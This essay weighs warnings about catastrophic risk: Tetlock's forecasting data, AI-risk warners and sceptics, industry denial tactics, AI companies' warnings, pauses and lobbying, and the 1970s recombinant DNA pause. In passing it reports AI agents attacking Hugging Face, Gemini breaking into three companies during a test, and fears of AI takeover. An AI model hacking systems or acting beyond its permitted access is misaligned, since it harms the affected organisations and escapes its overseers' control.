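The reviewer Warwick points out that the book's Cassandras had not been ignored, although some had worked for decades to get a hearing. Clarke wanted a small National Warning Office in the White House to look for neglected dangers. McCluskey thought the office was cheap enough to be worth trying, though the book gave him little hope that it would make much difference. Such an office would only have to decide which warnings deserve a closer look, and a rough list of factors may be good enough for that.

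### Tetlock on confident experts

McCluskey recommends Philip Tetlock's work for data-based advice on forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected over 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics and compared them with what happened. The average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, reaches a similar conclusion about human forecasters in general.

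Tetlock called experts who explained everything by one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many small ideas foxes. Hedgehogs were more confident than foxes but less accurate, particularly about the distant future in their own field. Experts whom the media often consulted also tended to be less accurate. Hedgehogs did make more bold predictions that came true, but they also raised more false alarms. A book that collects spectacular correct predictions will therefore include many by hedgehogs, and a reader could easily mistake the hedgehogs' confidence for insight.

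In later tournaments, Tetlock found "superforecasters", ordinary people who were consistently accurate and revised their estimates often, in small steps. Most of their questions were settled within about a year, so their record is weaker evidence that they can forecast events decades away.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of earning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI on this related question, which is a reason to put less weight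 on their estimates of the risk.

### AI's warners and doubters

In a 2017 article, Clarke and Eddy called Yudkowsky "a divisive figure" and asked whether he was a modern Cassandra. He told them that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. He has the sense of responsibility and the off-putting manner of Clarke's Cassandras, but he lacks the traits Clarke stresses most, because his case rests more on argument than on data he has collected, and he had predicted a disaster before.

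*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers building such an AI in a basement with little computing power, but AI companies have since needed huge amounts of computing power and data.

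The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, and its author later conceded in the comments that they did not fully support his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. A critic there replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers, and that effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This reply gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt his near certainty of doom, because people who are first to see a danger may also exaggerate it.

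Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit Clarke's description better. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, and neither was known for predicting disasters. Mazur found that warnings from scientists were true more often than other warnings. But his finding concerned ordinary research, whereas Hinton and Bengio have warned largely through interviews and public statements. Hinton has also made a confident forecast that failed. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ and train them.

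Some researchers resigned from AI companies in 2026 and warned the public about the technology. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that a person is sincere and feels responsible, but sincere people can be wrong, as Paul Ehrlich was about mass famine in the 1970s. Reporters also hear less from colleagues who know the same systems and stayed, so the resignations are a one-sided sample of insiders' views.

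The best-known doubters have similar strengths and have made similar mistakes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said in 2022 that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, just before several years of rapid progress. His complaint that these systems make things up has lasted better. Marcus also gave a different kind of warning when he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

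Tetlock's results count equally against extreme confidence on either side, whether LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% or Yudkowsky's near certainty. Clarke's traits do not favour either side. One could score LeCun as a Cassandra, because he is a recognised expert who tells companies, often bluntly, that they are spending fortunes on the wrong approach. His critics have a financial stake in that approach, and acting on his warning would upset their plans.

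## Industries that denied hazards and an industry that announces one

Companies that profit from a hazardous product have usually denied the hazard. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this denial through American disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, and found that some of the same people took part in several of them. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, oversaw research grants for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds and later co-founded an institute that disputed the science of global warming. Fred Singer, another physicist, cast doubt on acid rain, ozone loss and the dangers of second-hand smoke. Oreskes and Conway think such men were motivated less by money than by a Cold War belief that regulation led towards socialism.

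Companies and their allies only had to persuade the public that scientists still disagreed, without showing that a product was safe. They paid for research into other causes, promoted the few qualified doubters and pressed journalists to give both sides equal space. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. Casper and colleagues call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook". Oreskes and Conway chose disputes in which the doubters were wrong, so their book can't show how often a company that asks for more evidence is hiding something.

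### Technology companies and university research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They identified four things that tobacco money bought: a responsible public image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over which questions scientists studied, and friendly academics the industry could use in public debates. They then looked for the same effects in computer science and counted how many professors at four leading North American universities had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies.

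| Professors | Funding known | Funded by a technology company | Share of those known | Share if none or all of the rest were funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 of 267 | 77 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 83 of 135 | 48 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 33 of 49 | 19 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The share was the same for AI ethics as for AI in general, so the table doesn't suggest that companies singled out their potential critics. It does show how many of those potential critics had taken the companies' money. Also counting past jobs and student grants raises the figure for AI ethics to 32 of the 33.

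Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to distort research. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, and nobody has a comparable archive for technology companies. But leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Google has also dismissed a critical group's work because Oracle, a rival, funded the group, which concedes that funding can influence research. All this evidence concerns harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, though, where the technology industry has behaved much like older industries.

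### What the heads of AI companies say

By contrast, several AI companies warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

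Anthropic repeated the warning to investors in its October 2026 prospectus, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but the list from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that isn't expected to cause a catastrophe, ran to 50,400. The blogger thezvi even complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company.

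There are three main ways to read such statements, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Admission:** the companies are telling the truth against their own interest | They warn even when it costs them, and give up revenue or a lead over rivals |
| **Promotion:** the warnings sell the product or distract from other harms | They avoid real costs, and support rules that mainly hurt competitors |
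| **Competition:** the fear is sincere, but rivals limit what anyone does about it | They ask for rules that bind everyone, take small steps alone and drop promises that rivals don't match |

### Whether the warnings are promotion

The computer scientist Andrew Ng told a conference in New Delhi that talk of wiping out humanity wins publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful, and helps companies persuade governments to block cheaper or free models, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues more carefully that such warnings work as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning of them may be sincere.

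Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives good evidence that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell shares. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. Amodei was debating the subject in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Many researchers with no company to promote are also worried.

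That is strong evidence that these men believed what they said, but weaker evidence that they were right. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely both to fear it and to start a company that builds it. The founders of AI companies are therefore a skewed sample of informed opinion, even if they are all honest.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Vague talk of future danger may help to sell a chatbot, but Google evidently didn't expect news of actual break-ins to do so, or it would have been glad to publicise them.

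Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions, argues that AI companies have reversed the strategy of the cigarette makers' 1953 meeting. He says they talk about future catastrophe, rather than ask for more evidence of present harm, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He points out that Musk called for a moratorium on powerful new models in March 2023 but did not observe one. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

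His main evidence is a sequence of events in Brussels. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This sequence doesn't show that the warning led to the push to weaken the Act. The Act passed in 2024 with rules on discrimination still in it and new duties for the makers of the most capable models, which is roughly what someone worried about both discrimination and extinction would have wanted.

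Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the diversion argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Those who read about extinction became more worried about extinction but no less worried about bias or misinformation. However, the experiments measured only the views of ordinary readers, and politicians with limited time for legislation may still have to choose which of these risks to address.

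### What the companies gave up

A warning is easy to give when it requires no sacrifice, so what companies did when caution would put them at a disadvantage is more useful evidence. The first example counts against the admission reading. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and, as Semafor reported at the time, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that thought its next model might kill everyone would be unlikely to make its caution depend on its lead. The change is what we would expect under the competition reading.

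In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter about pacing the frontier, and Amodei linked to it when he adopted the phrase in September. Promotion doesn't explain the letter very well, because a company can promote its models without employees who want it to slow down. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and most signatories presumably kept working on the models.

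OpenAI interrupted its work several times after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models after more trouble with agents. At the end of that month it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. These decisions cost far more than a speech does, but they are still weak evidence that the company fears human extinction, since a carmaker will also stop selling a car with faulty brakes.

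Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Anthropic committed to one of them on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The other two require companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that evaluators have been let in but have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

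Anthropic went further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" to earlier launches. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

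A sceptical software blog, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, raises several objections:

- Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one.
- The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as a business risk.
- Anthropic launched other new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the products it was selling arrived on time.

The blog accepts that something did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $90 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy it, so the rise is weaker evidence that the announcement was promotion than it appears.

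Competition explains the details best. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but Nolan reports that Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei also calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei wants to limit, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

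### Lobbying

The companies' lobbying has been less consistent than their speeches. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill on advanced AI. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The dispute doesn't fit Ng's theory well. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the burden would have fallen mostly on the largest companies, and two of them opposed it.

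In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. OpenAI's chief executive had warned of extinction from AI, a warning that seems to call for the kind of law the fund was meant to oppose.

Anthropic's position since November is harder to explain as self-interest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company that wanted to protect itself would instead ask Congress for a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. But Congress has not passed the kind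 of law Amodei wants, so Anthropic has given up little so far by taking this position.

### The companies and investors who play the risk down

Denial has not disappeared from the industry. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should make new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk over existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article did not list, including to Meta. A note added later says that several signatories have unlisted affiliations but does not name them.

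Yann LeCun, who left Meta and now runs his own AI company, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is that a few companies will control AI, because people will get most of their information through it. Ng calls the attack on Hugging Face an engineering problem of the kind that aviation has repeatedly solved. Both men may well be right, and LeCun's fear of concentrated power doesn't depend on whether AI can escape control. But both also have businesses that strict rules could hurt, so a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount their reassurances too.

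A company's denial is weak evidence. Suppose a company with a profitable product would deny a hazard 90% of the time if the hazard were real, and always if it were not. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so a reader who had put the chance of a hazard at 10% should lower it only to about 9%. Private documents can be stronger evidence, as Exxon's accurate projections of warming were, and so can a reversal like DuPont's on CFCs.

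### Biologists who warned about their own work

Sincere insiders can be wrong about the size of a danger, as molecular biologists were in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Related strains live in the human gut, and Berg put off the experiment after a colleague worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until the risks were better understood.

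Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. They deferred a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976.

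Scientists then tested the fear in experiments published in 1979. They put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, if they infected the mice at all. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules around the same time, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Biologists have since done an enormous number of these experiments, and Berg wrote in 2008 that no one had reported harm to public health.

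The precautions may have prevented a few early accidents, but laboratories later dropped most of them and the danger still did not appear. The fear that ordinary recombinant DNA work would start epidemics was therefore close to a false alarm.

Berg and his colleagues had a stronger claim to be disinterested than anyone who runs an AI company. They stopped their own experiments for months while competing for discoveries, and few of them had money at stake, although Stanford applied for a patent on the recombinant DNA technique in 1974. They were still wrong about how dangerous the technique was, because they were reasoning about something nobody had tried. But they handled their ignorance well by keeping the pause short, applying it to everyone, and using the time to design precautions that they could relax when the evidence came in. Amodei's plan resembles theirs, except that he has shareholders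 and rivals, and nobody can test an AI takeover in a laboratory animal.

### How much a company's warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if there were little danger. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how much the three readings differ. They start from a 10% chance of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9), the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey.

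| Reading | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Competition | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| Promotion | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |

If the industry's warning is an admission, the third column still isn't zero, because honest people sometimes raise false alarms, as Berg's group did. If the warning is promotion, it is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

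A reader unsure which reading is correct can combine them. Suppose the reader gives admission a 20% chance, competition 50% and promotion 30%, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a warning is then:

- if the danger is real: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.52
- if it is not: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.295

The ratio is 0.52 / 0.295 ≈ 1.8, which raises 10% to about 16%. This increase is modest, and it probably overstates the effect for most people. The researchers whose median answer was 10% had already heard the companies' warnings, so their answer already reflects part of this evidence.

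Hearing the warning from more executives doesn't help much either, because their warnings are not independent. Similar arguments worried Amodei, Altman and Musk more than ten years ago. A company could make its warning more persuasive by making a sacrifice it would not make if it thought the danger was small, and by letting outsiders verify that sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay partly does this, but only Anthropic knows how much it lost by delaying.
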